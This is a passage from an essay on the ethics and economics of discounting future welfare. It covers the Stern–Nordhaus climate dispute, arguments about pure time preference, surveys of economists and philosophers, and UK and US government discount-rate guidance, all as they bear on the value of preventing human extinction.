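The best-known dispute about discounting is over climate change. The *Stern Review*, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government, set δ at 0.1% to allow for the chance of extinction. It set η at 1 and g at 1.3%, which gives a social discount rate of 1.4%. Other climate economists had mostly used rates of 4% to 6%, and the American economist William Nordhaus used about 5%.

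At a discount rate of 1.4%, preventing a million dollars of climate damage a hundred years from now is worth up to $249,000 today. At 5%, it is worth up to $7,600, about a thirtieth as much. Stern concluded that the world should cut emissions widely and at once, while Nordhaus favoured a "climate-policy ramp" of modest cuts that gradually increase. Greaves reports that their disagreement comes almost entirely from the discount rates. Nordhaus's main criticism in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007) was that the case for extreme immediate action depended decisively on a near-zero δ combined with a particular assumption about utility.

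Nordhaus set δ at 1.5%. Putting that figure into Stern's formula and leaving everything else unchanged raises the discount rate to 2.8% and lowers the $249,000 to $63,000. The change in δ alone therefore cuts the amount worth spending by three quarters, which is enough to change whether many policies are worthwhile. The rest of the gap between Stern and Nordhaus comes from Nordhaus's larger allowance for growth. That allowance drops out for extinction, so the two would differ only over δ. A constant future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare at Stern's δ and 67 at Nordhaus's, a factor of 15.

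Nordhaus thought economists should find the discount rate on goods by looking at markets, and he cited returns on investment of around 6%. Greaves quotes him as calling the rate a "positive concept", meaning a matter of fact. He also accused Stern of inconsistency. If the true return were even 4%, then with η at 1 and g at 1.3%, δ would have to be 2.7%, and with δ at 0.1%, η would have to be 3. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was also sceptical of Stern's very low rate, but argued that economists are much more uncertain than they think about which interest rate to use for climate change.

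There are two different arguments for following markets. One is that a project should be compared with other uses of the same money. If investments return 5% a year, $7,600 invested today grows to a million dollars in a century. Spending $249,000 today to prevent a million dollars of damage then would be wasteful, because investing that money instead would leave future people with over $30 million.

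That is a good argument when the damage is a loss of goods and someone will actually set up the fund. But it only shows that investing would be better than the climate project. The climate project could still be better than spending the money on consumption now, which is what societies often do instead. Greaves adds that market returns leave out the harm investments do to third parties, such as through pollution, so they can overstate what society gains. For extinction the argument is much weaker, since no fund can compensate people who never exist. At most it is a reason to invest now and spend more on prevention later, and that does nothing about the dangers in the meantime.

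The other argument is based on democracy. Interest rates reflect how willing people are to give up consumption now for consumption later, so a government that uses a lower discount rate replaces its citizens' preferences with its own morality. Nordhaus accused Stern of taking the "lofty vantage point of the world social planner", and Weitzman spoke of paternalism.

Tyler Cowen and Parfit answered that impatience about one's own life is irrelevant here. Someone who spends now and has less at seventy bears the loss themselves, and their choice does not show that they think their great-grandchildren's welfare matters less. John Broome objected that future people have no vote, though long-term policies affect them profoundly. Tarsney thinks a different reply is more decisive. Even if politicians must do whatever voters want, voters still have to decide what they ought to want. How much later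 people matter is a moral question, and voters can't answer it by consulting their own preferences, which interest rates can reveal.

### The case for a zero rate

The main argument for setting δ at zero is impartiality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) quotes the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who thought it clear that the time at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness "from the universal point of view". He made an exception for uncertainty, since people know less about how their acts will affect posterity, but that is a point about probability, not about the value of later happiness. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and thought it came merely from a weak imagination.

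Neither of them offers much of an argument, and Ramsey lists the principle among the assumptions of his model. He may not always have held it, since he seemed to accept discounting in an earlier after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) favours the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate and his paper was about the rate for public decisions.

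Nordhaus traced Stern's near-zero δ to the British utilitarian tradition, but many people outside that tradition also support it. *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* cites John Rawls, perhaps the most prominent critic of utilitarianism in the twentieth century, who also found no grounds for pure time preference. This agreement is some evidence that the case against pure time preference doesn't depend on adding up happiness.

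Tarsney retells a case of Parfit's that illustrates what rejecting the principle involves. At the same cost, a government can prevent either a minor catastrophe in 100 years or a much greater one in 200. Suppose the first would kill one million people and the second four million. With δ at 1.5%, an extra century divides the weight of a death by 4.4, so the government should save the one million. Hardly anyone alive today will know anyone in either group, and it is hard to think of a reason to prefer the smaller one.

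Cowen's argument starts from the Pareto principle, which says that an outcome is better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. In Greaves's version, Sarah could live in this century or the next, her life would go slightly better in the next, and everyone else is equally well off either way. Suppose her welfare would be 70 if she lived now and 75 if she lived a hundred years later. The Pareto principle favours the later life, but at a δ of 1.5% the 75 counts for only 17, so discounting ranks the later life as much worse. In reality nobody could be born a century later and still be the same person, but a wrong answer in an imaginary case still counts against a theory of value.

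If δ also applies to the past, a death 500 years ago was as bad as 1,700 equally tragic deaths today, which is absurd. If it applies only to the future, people's judgements change as time passes. Greaves imagines Ben, who on Monday counts each further day's pleasure as worth 60% less, though he regards past and present pleasures as equal. He can have one doughnut on Tuesday or two on Wednesday. On Monday he values the two Wednesday doughnuts at only 0.8 of the Tuesday one, so he chooses Tuesday. By Wednesday he thinks two would have been better, and he could have predicted this regret when he chose. Greaves notes that such regret is less serious than planning something and then trying to reverse it. It counts against a forward-only δ, but probably not decisively.

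Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) objects that discounting affects more than remote strangers, because it also ranks people who are alive at the same time. With δ at 3% and 25 years between generations, the lifetime welfare of people over 50 counts twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's. A defender could reply that a grandmother's welfare in 2040 has the same weight as her grandson's in 2040, and that his life counts for less overall only because more of it lies in the future. But this still puts the grandson at a disadvantage because of when he was born.

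The philosopher Simon Caney, who also rejects utilitarianism, argues that the date at which a person lives shouldn't affect their moral status, because it doesn't make them more or less deserving or their needs less pressing. *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* replies that people can be justified in caring more about some than others without thinking that anyone has a lower status. A man who cares most about his wife needn't believe that everyone else should too. His reason is agent-relative, meaning that it comes from his own ties to her. If people have ties of this kind to the generations closest to them, they might be entitled to give later generations less weight, even though a life in the year 3000 is worth just as much as a life today.

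## Arguments for counting later people for less

Few defenders of a positive δ claim that later happiness is worth less in itself. In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995), the economist Kenneth Arrow called it reasonable to treat all generations alike. He still concluded that δ must be positive, because he thought equal treatment would demand too much of people alive now.

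### Arrow's sacrifice argument

Suppose only the present generation could make an investment that paid its successors $1 a year forever for every $100 it gave up. Without discounting, the endless gains would outweigh the finite loss, so the present generation should invest more unless it was already investing its whole income.

A one-off opportunity like this is artificial, so Arrow also considered an economy in which every generation can invest on the same terms. Suppose a country has $1 million of capital per person, which returns 6% a year, or $60,000. It can consume this income or add it to the capital. Saving another dollar is worthwhile if the return is higher than the social discount rate, which by the Ramsey formula is δ + ηg, so under the best plan the two are equal. With δ at zero and η at 1.5,

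1.5 × g = 6%, so g = 4%

Consumption should therefore grow by 4% a year. It can keep doing so only if the capital also grows by 4% a year, which takes $40,000 of the $60,000. The country therefore has to save two thirds of its income. When δ is zero, this fraction is always 1/η, whatever the return on capital.

Arrow cited estimates that put η at 1.5 or less, so treating generations equally would require saving at least two thirds of income. He called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". Even Ramsey admitted that his rule required far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. Arrow very tentatively proposed a δ of about 1%.

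In this example, a δ of 1% lowers the growth rate to 3.3% and reduces saving only from two thirds of income to 56%. Cutting saving to 20% would take a δ of 4.2%, which gives welfare a century away about a sixtieth of its weight today. Someone who thinks saving two thirds of income is too much could instead conclude that η is larger, since an η of 3 halves the saving rate, or that new technology will make later generations rich without so much saving.

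Tarsney's more basic objection is that a limit on what morality can demand has nothing to do with time. Full concern for the world's poor would also require enormous sacrifices, but nobody proposes discounting people's welfare by their distance from us. An American with a little money to give should prevent two cases of malaria in Ethiopia rather than one in Belize, even though Ethiopia is farther away. Similarly, a generation can decide how much it is prepared to give up and then do as much good as possible with it, whenever that good occurs. Parfit's two catastrophes showed how a δ of 1.5% gets this wrong, and any δ that always stays above some positive level does the same if the later date is distant enough.

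The two cases differ because the world's poor are worse off than the donor, while later generations will probably be better off than the present one. That makes it seem less fair to ask for large sacrifices on behalf of later generations, but the ηg term already accounts for this. Tarsney's reply seems right to separate the two questions, and it greatly limits what the sacrifice argument can show about extinction. A society that refuses to spend more than 2% of its income on later generations must still decide how to spend that 2%, and the argument gives it no reason to make extinction risk a lower priority. The society can, however, reject a duty to keep spending for as long as another dollar would do more expected good than harm.

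Arrow's lecture ends close to this position. He suggests that each generation may give extra weight to its own welfare and a lower weight to everyone later, with all very distant generations counting equally. If that lower weight is a tenth, Bostrom's one-in-a-hundred-million cut in extinction risk is worth 10 million lives instead of 100 million, and a life a million years from now counts as much as one a thousand years from now.

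A constant yearly discount rate appears again in Arrow's account, but only as a prediction of how generations will behave. No generation controls what its successors do with the capital it leaves them, so each one saves according to how much it expects the next to pass on. The economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had analysed this as a game in 1968. Arrow notes that generations end up saving roughly as if everyone applied one constant discount rate, even though nobody does. This may predict saving well, but it gives no reason to think that lives matter less the further they are in the future.

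### Futures without end

If the future never ends, adding up undiscounted welfare stops working. A world where everyone has a welfare of 1 forever and a world where everyone has 2 both have an infinite total, though the second is plainly better. The economists Tjalling Koopmans and Peter Diamond found in the 1960s that the trouble goes deeper than sums. Some natural conditions on any ranking of endless futures conflict with treating generations equally. A simple version of the conflict uses three conditions:

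- Equal treatment: if two generations swap welfare levels, the future is neither better nor worse.
- Sensitivity: if one generation gains and nobody loses, the future is better.
- Continuity: suppose every future in an endless series is at least as good as some future A, and each generation's welfare eventually settles at a fixed level as the series goes on. Then the future made up of those levels is also at least as good as A.

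Let A be the future in which the first generation has a welfare of 1 and everyone else has 0. Equal treatment implies that it would be just as good if the second generation had the 1 instead, or the thousandth, or the millionth. As the 1 moves later and later, each generation's welfare eventually becomes 0 and stays there. Continuity then implies that a future in which everyone has 0 is at least as good as A. But sensitivity implies that it is worse, since the first generation loses and nobody gains.

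Arrow regarded Koopmans's work as a "crushing answer" to the case for equal treatment. But the contradiction only shows that one of the conditions must be dropped, and in this version continuity is the easiest to doubt. It allows a benefit to stop affecting the ranking if it comes late enough, which is very close to assuming that distant welfare doesn't matter. In 1980, the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed that a complete ranking can treat generations equally and satisfy the other Koopmans–Diamond conditions if it doesn't have to be continuous in their sense. Another option is to accept that some pairs of endless futures have no ranking.

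Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, keep continuity but consider only futures that will almost certainly end. They count everyone who comes to exist equally, but weight each generation by the chance that humanity survives long enough for it to exist, given dangers such as supervolcanoes and the ageing of the Sun. The weighted total is finite if there are limits to how good or bad a life can be and the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. For example, with a steady population and a 0.1% annual risk of extinction, humanity has an expected future of about 1,000 years, so the expected number of people is finite.

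This is a good answer to the mathematical problem, but the model treats the risks that determine its weights as beyond human control, so those weights can't be used to value reducing the risks.

Chichilnisky and colleagues also report that Koopmans was originally studying the preferences of an individual consumer. They add that, in Diamond's view, if these results rule out equal treatment of generations, economists shouldn't use them to settle whether to discount later people's welfare. The economist Partha Dasgupta has pointed out that even someone who accepts discounting for this reason needs only an arbitrarily small positive δ. If δ is one part in a trillion a year, welfare that is constant forever has a finite total, and Bostrom's billion-year future keeps 99.95% of its value. The mathematics of endless futures therefore doesn't support a δ of 1%, and it hardly affects the priority of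 preventing extinction.

The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Climate Ethics* (2017), argues that a zero rate, taken literally, has either absurd or extremely radical implications. One follows from applying the sacrifice argument to endless time. Each generation would have a reason to invest instead of consuming, because later people would get more out of the proceeds. But every later generation would have the same reason, so nobody would ever enjoy the results.

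Tarsney doubts that discounting is a good solution to the problem of endless waiting, and illustrates this with a bargain with Satan. Someone is in Hell by mistake, and Satan offers compensation that doubles in value each day they wait to collect it. If they don't discount, they never leave. If each day counts for only 49% as much as the day before, doubling no longer makes it worth waiting, but Satan can offer to triple the compensation. The same discounting also makes them accept one day in Heaven followed by eternity in Hell, because all the later days together count for only 0.49 + 0.49² + ... = 0.96 as much as the first. A higher discount rate protects them from endless waiting but makes them even more willing to accept the second bargain.

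### Partiality towards nearer generations

In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen develops the idea that people may be entitled to give less weight to generations more distantly related to them, which he calls "discounting for kinship". The next generation is this generation's children, and each later generation is more distantly related. Kinship here means whatever makes family ties matter, which may or may not be biological.

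Parfit had rejected the idea as a basis for ordinary discounting. He accepted that people may favour their own families, but argued that special relationships make no difference to whether they may inflict grave harms. A father may spend more on his own child than on a stranger's, but that doesn't make it more acceptable to poison the stranger's child.

Mogensen answers that relationships seem to matter even here. Many people think a driver may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one, but this seems much harder to justify if the one is the driver's own child. Mogensen also points to the non-identity problem, which on some accounts means that a large policy can't harm people in the distant future at all. This helps answer Parfit's objection, but it doesn't make distant suffering unimportant, and Mogensen doesn't claim that it does.

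Parfit also objected that family ties don't weaken by a steady percentage forever. People owe some concern to complete strangers, and surely owe their own descendants at least as much. Only the extra concern for descendants shrinks with each generation, so δ has to fall towards zero and the weight of later welfare must level off. Economists usually avoid a falling δ because it leads to plans that later generations will predictably want to change. Mogensen accepts this result. It would be a fault in one person to keep reversing their plans without learning anything new, but different generations can rationally disagree because they are different people with different families.

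The lowest weight that later people can be given depends on how much people may favour their own group over living strangers. Descendants can't count for less than strangers, so anyone who discounts welfare 500 years from now at a δ of 1.5% must also value a benefit to one member of their own group more than the same benefit to 1,710 strangers alive today. Mogensen finds this much favouritism excessive and suggests that the weight should probably never fall below 1/500. At a constant rate of 1.5%, the weight reaches that level after about 420 years, and discounting for kinship would have to stop there.

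Kinship also gives people no reason to discount strangers for being born later. Suppose a Norwegian can pay either to help poor families in Bangladesh today or to protect Bangladeshis from floods in 2150. If the Norwegian is related to neither group, δ should be zero for this choice. The same is true for most donors choosing between malaria nets in Africa and the survival of humanity, except that a small share of future people will be their descendants.

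To get a discount rate that a whole society could use, Mogensen asks what humanity should do together. Suppose two mothers' children are drowning alongside a stranger, and the mothers can save no one alone but two of the three together. It seems clear that they should save their own children, although neither has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger. So a group can have reasons for partiality that no member has individually. Since future people will all be descendants of humanity as a whole, humanity might likewise have special reason to care about the next generation, who are its children, and somewhat less reason to care about each generation after that.

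Mogensen leaves open who belongs to this group and whether it can act as one. Parents' reasons can't simply pass to the group, since humanity isn't anyone's parent. Even if the idea works, it doesn't allow humanity to discount more steeply. There are no living strangers outside humanity, but there could have been, for instance on another planet, and Mogensen sees no reason why their absence should make distant descendants matter less. Most of this partiality is also optional. Parents may buy their child an expensive present instead of buying a cheaper one and giving the difference to charity, but they don't have to. Similarly, humanity may be entitled to use a weight as low as 1/500 without being required to.

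With a weight of 1/500, Bostrom's cut in extinction risk is still worth at least 200,000 lives, whereas a constant δ of 1.5% reduces it to about 7. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for pandemic preparation, with 10^18 future lives, $100 would still save about 0.4 lives after applying the 1/500 weight, more than ten times as many as the same amount spent on bednets. With 10^14 future lives, it would save almost none. Mogensen accepts that vast future populations could still dominate the calculation, and thinks people should be open to the possibility of owing very great sacrifices to later generations. Discounting for kinship therefore doesn't achieve what Arrow wanted from a positive δ.

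Partiality also affects the priority of climate change and extinction differently. Much of the damage from today's emissions will fall on later generations, so favouring nearer ones makes it less urgent to prevent. Extinction this century would kill people alive now, along with their children and grandchildren, whom they may favour most. Someone who is partial in this way has a weaker reason to care about the billion years of future generations that extinction would rule out, but still has a very strong reason to prevent extinction soon.

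J. Paul Kelleher argues that the Ramsey formula leaves room for partiality, because economists can keep Ramsey's mathematics without his utilitarianism. They can use the discounted sum to rank what a particular society should do, given its special ties and responsibilities. Philosophers have often assumed that economists use the formula only to measure how good outcomes are from a universal point of view, which Kelleher considers a mistake. In *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change* (2024), he accepts most, but not all, of philosophers' criticism of economists who tie discount rates to market interest rates.

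Kelleher's point is a reply to people who reject δ only because a later life is worth as much as an earlier one. It doesn't show how large δ should be, or that δ should stay the same every year. Critics can also reply that it would be clearer to value everyone's welfare equally and add a separate rule about how far a society may favour its own members. That seems better for extinction, where a small-looking δ can remove nearly all of the value in question.

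### Sharing the work between generations

Beard and Kaczmarek's *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* starts from the fact that people can affect the future but not the past. Someone who is ill today can get further help only from people alive during the rest of their life. Someone born in 2200 can benefit from what people do today and from everything that others do in between. If every generation cared equally about everyone it could help, later people would receive more care in total.

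Beard and Kaczmarek compare this to a mining accident in which injured miners lie in two shafts, A and B, joined by a tunnel that people can only pass through from A to B. The injured in B can get help from both shafts, but the injured in A can get help only from their own. They think the able-bodied miners in A should therefore give some priority to the injured in A, even though all the lives are worth the same.

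Beard and Kaczmarek also argue that efficiency can put an unfair burden on whoever happens to be best placed to help. A miner climbing out past many trapped colleagues could help each of them more easily than rescuers on the surface could, but it would still be wrong to leave all the work to her. Early generations are in a similar position because their investments have the longest time to grow. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that it is fair to expect present people to pay for a future benefit if the benefit exceeds the cost by more than the long-term interest rate.

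Unlike the mining cases, this test supplies a yearly rate. But it is a rule about which costs are fair to impose, and it depends on what savers and borrowers happen to want. The mining cases support only some extra concern for people whom nobody else can help. Beard and Kaczmarek also acknowledge a difficulty that they leave for later work. If people today were confident that later generations would fail to help one another, it is unclear why people today should still rely on those generations to do so.

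Extinction is the clearest example of a harm that later generations cannot repair, because if humanity dies out in 2080, nobody will be alive in 2200. Beard and Kaczmarek's argument therefore supports leaving some future poverty for richer generations to address, but it gives people today strong reason to deal with the extinction risks of their own lifetimes.

Heath makes a similar argument about institutions. A city council looks after its own residents first, even if its members believe that people elsewhere matter just as much, because local help is cheaper and the council knows more about local needs. In the same way, each generation might take responsibility mainly for itself and the next one or two. Tarsney objects that a government's duty not to cause disasters doesn't weaken with distance. Cost-benefit analyses also include the cost and uncertainty of helping distant people already,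 so adding a discount rate for these factors would count them twice. Heath's division of labour has the same implication for extinction as the mining cases, since it makes the dangers of this century the responsibility of people living in it.

Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that a positive δ would weaken the case for reducing existential risk only slightly. That is plausible if δ represents the modest extra concern their examples support, but not if it is a constant 1.5%. They add that discounting makes it more important to ensure that humanity has a future at all than to make that future as large as possible. This is true of gains that would come very late, such as settling distant planets, but not of improvements that begin at once and last as long as humanity does. Ord showed that δ cancels out of the comparison between those improvements and survival.

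Another proposal gives less weight, or none, to people who don't exist yet. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that on the strictest version, where only people now alive count, δ should follow the yearly death rate, which was about 0.8% in 2021. But a constant 0.8% still gives welfare a weight of 0.45 after a century, when almost everyone alive today will be dead, and the weight keeps falling after that even though hardly any of them are left to die. Tarsney concludes that anyone who holds this kind of view should represent it directly, by giving present people one weight and everyone else another.

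### Discounting for risk

In *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (2019), the philosopher Kian Mintz-Woo defends a positive utility discount rate (δ). He argues that welfare in 2100 can count for less in today's decisions because it might not occur, though it would matter just as much as present welfare if it did.

Mintz-Woo allows this only for events that the model leaves out and that would make the choice of policy irrelevant once they happened. For climate policy, extinction from an unrelated cause usually qualifies. Following Stern, Mintz-Woo gives it a rate of 0.1% a year, or roughly a 10% chance within a century. People might also leave Earth for other planets, or live in sealed habitats that protect them from the climate. Mintz-Woo gives each of these a chance of about 1% by 2100, so each adds 0.01% a year, and δ becomes 0.12%.

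Broome has objected that listing every possible outcome with its probability and value would be more transparent than discounting for uncertainty. Mintz-Woo agrees that such a list would be ideal, but points out that discounting saves analysts from having to say how bad extinction would be. If extinction would be equally bad under two climate policies, analysts can compare the policies without knowing how bad that is. Discounting for uncertainty also avoids the absurd result that ancient deaths were worse than modern ones, because the past is settled.

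None of this justifies a constant rate over very long periods. Mintz-Woo thinks it reasonable to assign probabilities for perhaps the next 50 to 100 years, and only tentatively suggests extending the same rate beyond that. Analysts using this method also still have to value extinction when a policy is meant to prevent it, because the policy changes the probability of extinction and its benefit depends on how much would be lost.

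Other dangers that the policy leaves unchanged can still lower the expected length of the future it saves, but few dangers will stay outside human control for long. Tarsney notes that even the threat from asteroids depends on economic and technological progress, and that the best examples of uncontrollable dangers, such as nearby supernovae, are so unlikely in any one year that they justify at most a negligible discount rate.

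## Discount rates that experts, governments and the public accept

A government deciding whether to build a flood barrier needs a value for δ, even if philosophers can leave it open. Officials have mostly taken that value from economists. More recently, researchers have asked philosophers how much future people should count, and have asked members of the public how bad human extinction would be.

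### Surveys of economists and philosophers

Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, asked economists which discount rate governments should use for effects more than 100 years away. They identified 627 potential experts from work on discounting in 100 leading economics journals, and 197 replied in 2014. For δ, the rate of pure time preference, the most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%.

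For a project lasting thirty years, it makes little difference which of those three figures an official picks. For extinction it makes an enormous difference. Bostrom's billion-year future and his cut in risk of one in a hundred million come out as follows:

| δ | Who gives this answer | Value of the whole future, in years of present welfare | Value of the cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The commonest answer among economists | 1 billion | 100 million lives |
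| 0.075% | The median philosopher | 1,300 | 130 lives |
| 0.5% | The median economist | 200 | 20 lives |
| 1.1% | The mean of the economists | 91 | 9 lives |

Summarizing the experts with an average is risky because the value of cutting risk depends almost entirely on whether the discount rate is zero. Suppose four of ten experts choose zero and six choose 1.8%. Their mean rate is about 1.1%, which makes the cut in risk worth 9 lives. Averaging the experts' own valuations instead gives 40 million lives, but that method isn't neutral either, since the four experts at zero account for almost all of the total. The survey is good evidence that a zero rate is a mainstream view among economists who study discounting, but it can't be used to find a compromise between zero and 1%.

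The philosophers' figure comes from *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but disagree on why* (2023). Nesje, Drupp and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers in 2016 and 2017. Of the 46 they found who had published relevant work, 29 took part, but only 15 gave any numbers and 14 gave a value for δ. A few of the 14 chose high values, but the median was 0.075%, and the philosophers' answers were lower overall than the economists' by a statistically significant margin.

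The philosophers and economists nevertheless gave the same mean social discount rate, 2.27%. When asked for the range of rates they could accept, all but one of the philosophers who answered and 77% of the economists gave a range that included 2%.

The agreement comes from two differences that cancel out. The median philosopher chose a lower δ than the median economist, but a higher η, the figure for how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. A high η usually reflects a stronger dislike of inequality. Suppose consumption grows by 1.7% a year. The Ramsey formula then gives

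philosophers: 0.075% + 1.25 × 1.7% = 2.2%

economists: 0.5% + 1 × 1.7% = 2.2%

Nesje and colleagues ran both pairs of values through an updated version of DICE, Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. The model estimated the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $219 with the philosophers' values and $227 with the economists'. In both cases, it projected warming of about 1.4°C by the end of the century.

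This agreement doesn't extend to extinction, because the allowance for growth no longer applies and only δ remains. Based on the median answers, the philosophers would value a constant future at more than six times what the economists would.

The respondents' comments suggest that counting the positive answers overstates how many experts think later welfare matters less. Among those who argued for a δ above zero, the most common reason was the chance that humanity will not survive. One economist suggested "0.2% or so" for catastrophic risk. Someone who gives that answer may well think that a life in the year 3000, if there is one, would matter as much as a life today. A philosopher defended something close to Mogensen's discounting for kinship, with a positive rate that falls to zero over a few generations. A single figure for δ can't distinguish these positions from plain impatience, though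 they have very different implications for how much to spend on preventing extinction.

Many philosophers did not want to give a figure. All but one of the 29 wrote comments, and several objected that a formula for adding up discounted welfare leaves out too much, such as the rights of future people and how fairly income is distributed within a generation. Economists who were unhappy with the formula mostly wanted to extend it, for instance to cover uncertainty or the growing scarcity of nature. The 14 values for δ may therefore come disproportionately from philosophers who were already comfortable with the economists' framing of the problem.

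There is more reason to defer to these answers on growth and interest rates, where economists have relevant expertise and the two groups gave similar figures, than on δ. Nesje and colleagues say that economists have no special insight into the ethics of δ. Philosophers have spent longer on the arguments, and a consensus among philosophers who had reasoned independently would be some evidence that the arguments are good. But they don't have a consensus on δ, and 14 is a small sample. Their median is mainly useful for ruling out the idea that a near-zero rate is peculiar to Stern.

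### The British Green Book

The British government's manual for judging whether a policy is worth its cost is the Green Book, which the Treasury publishes. For over twenty years its standard discount rate was 3.5%. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance in force from February of that year, sets out the sum:

0.5% for pure time preference + 1% for catastrophic risk + 1 × 2% for growth = 3.5%

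The 1% for catastrophic risk, written L, covers unpredictable events that an appraisal would not normally include, such as disruption from natural disasters. It also includes a small premium because most projects pay off best when people are already doing well. It can't all be extinction risk, because a 1% chance of humanity dying out each year would mean a 63% chance within a century. Stern's allowance of 0.1% a year implies about 10%.

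The guidance lowers the rate for distant effects, to 3% after year 30 and 2.5% after year 75, because nobody knows what the right values will be that far ahead. Uncertainty has this effect because officials should average the weights that the possible rates give a future benefit, not the rates themselves. Suppose the correct rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A benefit 100 years away has a weight of either 0.37 or 0.008. The average is 0.19, the same as a constant rate of 1.7% would give. Over 300 years the equivalent rate is 1.2%, because the 5% case contributes almost nothing to the average by then.

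Two other rules in the February guidance bear on the philosophical dispute. Officials had to discount effects on health and life at 1.5%, a rate that leaves out the allowance for growth because another year of life does not lose value as incomes rise. For any project lasting more than 50 years, they also had to repeat the calculation with δ set to zero. The Treasury took this rule from Stern, who held that pure time preference was not ethically defensible where a policy causes large and irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present. Setting δ to zero raises the weight of a benefit in 100 years' time from about 0.05 to 0.08.

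In December 2025 the government asked two economists to review all this. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended a standard rate of 3%, made up as follows:

| Component | February 2026 | Recommended | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% | Best available evidence and expert opinion |
| Value of extra consumption (η) | 1 | 1.25 | UK evidence points to a figure between 1 and 1.5 |
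| Growth (g) | 2% | 1.5% | The old figure was the average for 1949 to 1999 |
| Rare disasters | None | −0.5% | Severe slumps make it worth setting more aside |
| Risk of the project (L) | 1% | 1% | Most projects pay off best in good times |

The components other than L add up to 1.875%. Freeman and Groom compared this with the return on inflation-linked government bonds, their own survey, and other countries' guidance, and rounded it to 2%. Adding 1% for L gives the 3%.

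They are candid that δ was hard to set. They describe the plausible values as "0 or 0.5%", and say that good estimates of what society prefers are scarce. CETEx's *How should the UK government be changing its approach to discounting* argued for zero, on the grounds that any higher figure favours the consumption of present generations in a way that is difficult to justify morally. The expert opinion that Freeman and Groom cite for 0.5% doesn't answer that argument. (The same figure was the economists' median in 2014, in a survey that Freeman and Groom helped to run.)

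The choice hardly matters for most of what a government does. Taking 0.5 percentage points off the discount rate raises the weight of a benefit 30 years away by 16%, and of one 100 years away by 65%, but it multiplies the weight of a benefit a thousand years away by nearly 150. A Treasury that mainly appraises roads and hospitals can reasonably choose a rate in between, but that compromise would also decide how much weight to give extinction, which it was not chosen to address.

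Freeman and Groom keep L at 1% but change its meaning. They found that the old figure mixed the risks of human extinction, individual death and a project becoming obsolete, in unspecified amounts. Their L adjusts for projects whose benefits are largest when people need them least. A new railway, for example, brings the largest benefits when the economy is booming, so its expected benefits are worth somewhat less than they appear. Models of social welfare could justify an L of about 0.5% and financial market data suggest 1.9%, and Freeman and Groom chose 1%.

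Other projects do the most good in bad times, when people are poorer and each pound is worth more to them. A pandemic preparedness programme, for example, does little in most years and a great deal in a terrible one. For these "social insurance" projects, Freeman and Groom recommend an L of −0.5%, which lowers the rate to 1.5%, though only where the Treasury agrees to an exception. With the lower rates they propose for later years, a benefit 100 years away would have a weight of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary project.

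This strongly favours some of the work that people worried about existential risk want to fund. But the reasoning assumes that there are survivors and that they are poorer than people today, so it can't be used to estimate how much would be lost if nobody survived. Freeman and Groom don't think a table of rates can answer such questions either. Beyond about 125 years, small changes in the assumptions change the result too much, and they want officials to analyse the effects on welfare directly. In a passage about environmental losses, they say that methods that value keeping options open are better suited to irreversible outcomes such as extinction.

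They would also drop the extra calculation with δ at zero, because they think the Treasury should have one best view of social welfare and use it consistently. For projects that affect later generations, they would instead list the benefits year by year without discounting, so that ministers could discuss fairness separately. This would show ministers the benefits themselves, but not how to weigh them. The calculation with δ at zero at least showed whether a project's approval depended on caring less about people because they will live later.

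Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the cut in the discount rate from 3.5% to 3% in the Budget, and the government will review the rate every five years.

### American rules

American agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The 2003 version told them to discount a regulation's effects at both 3% and 7%. The 3% was roughly the return on long-term government bonds after inflation, and the 7% roughly the return on private investment before tax. The circular recognized that "special ethical considerations arise when comparing benefits and costs across generations", and let agencies add a calculation at a lower but still positive rate.

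In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both figures with 2%, falling gradually for effects very far in the future. President Trump reversed this in January 2025 with Executive Order 14192, directing the budget office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version.

American policymakers have switched between discount rates that give very different weights to the next century. Preventing a million dollars of damage 100 years from now is worth about $138,000 today at 2%, $52,000 at 3% and $1,150 at 7%. Nesje and colleagues report that when the first Trump administration raised the rate from 3% to 7%, its estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide fell by a factor of seven. New York State lowered its rate from 3% to 2%, and its estimate rose from $40 to $125.

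None of these American rates includes a separate figure for δ. The 2% rate of 2023 matches the one that philosophers and economists supported, but officials derived it from bond returns. Most of the experts in the two surveys wanted a different basis for the rate. On average, the economists would give ethical considerations 61.5% of the weight in choosing a discount rate, and the philosophers 78.5%, with facts such as market returns making up the rest.

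### What the public thinks about extinction

Surveys of the public have mostly asked questions closer to the real issue than a yearly discount rate is. In the experiments by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, only 23% of British participants shared Parfit's view that extinction was the bigger step. To find out why, the researchers reminded some participants about the long-term future and tried two other changes.

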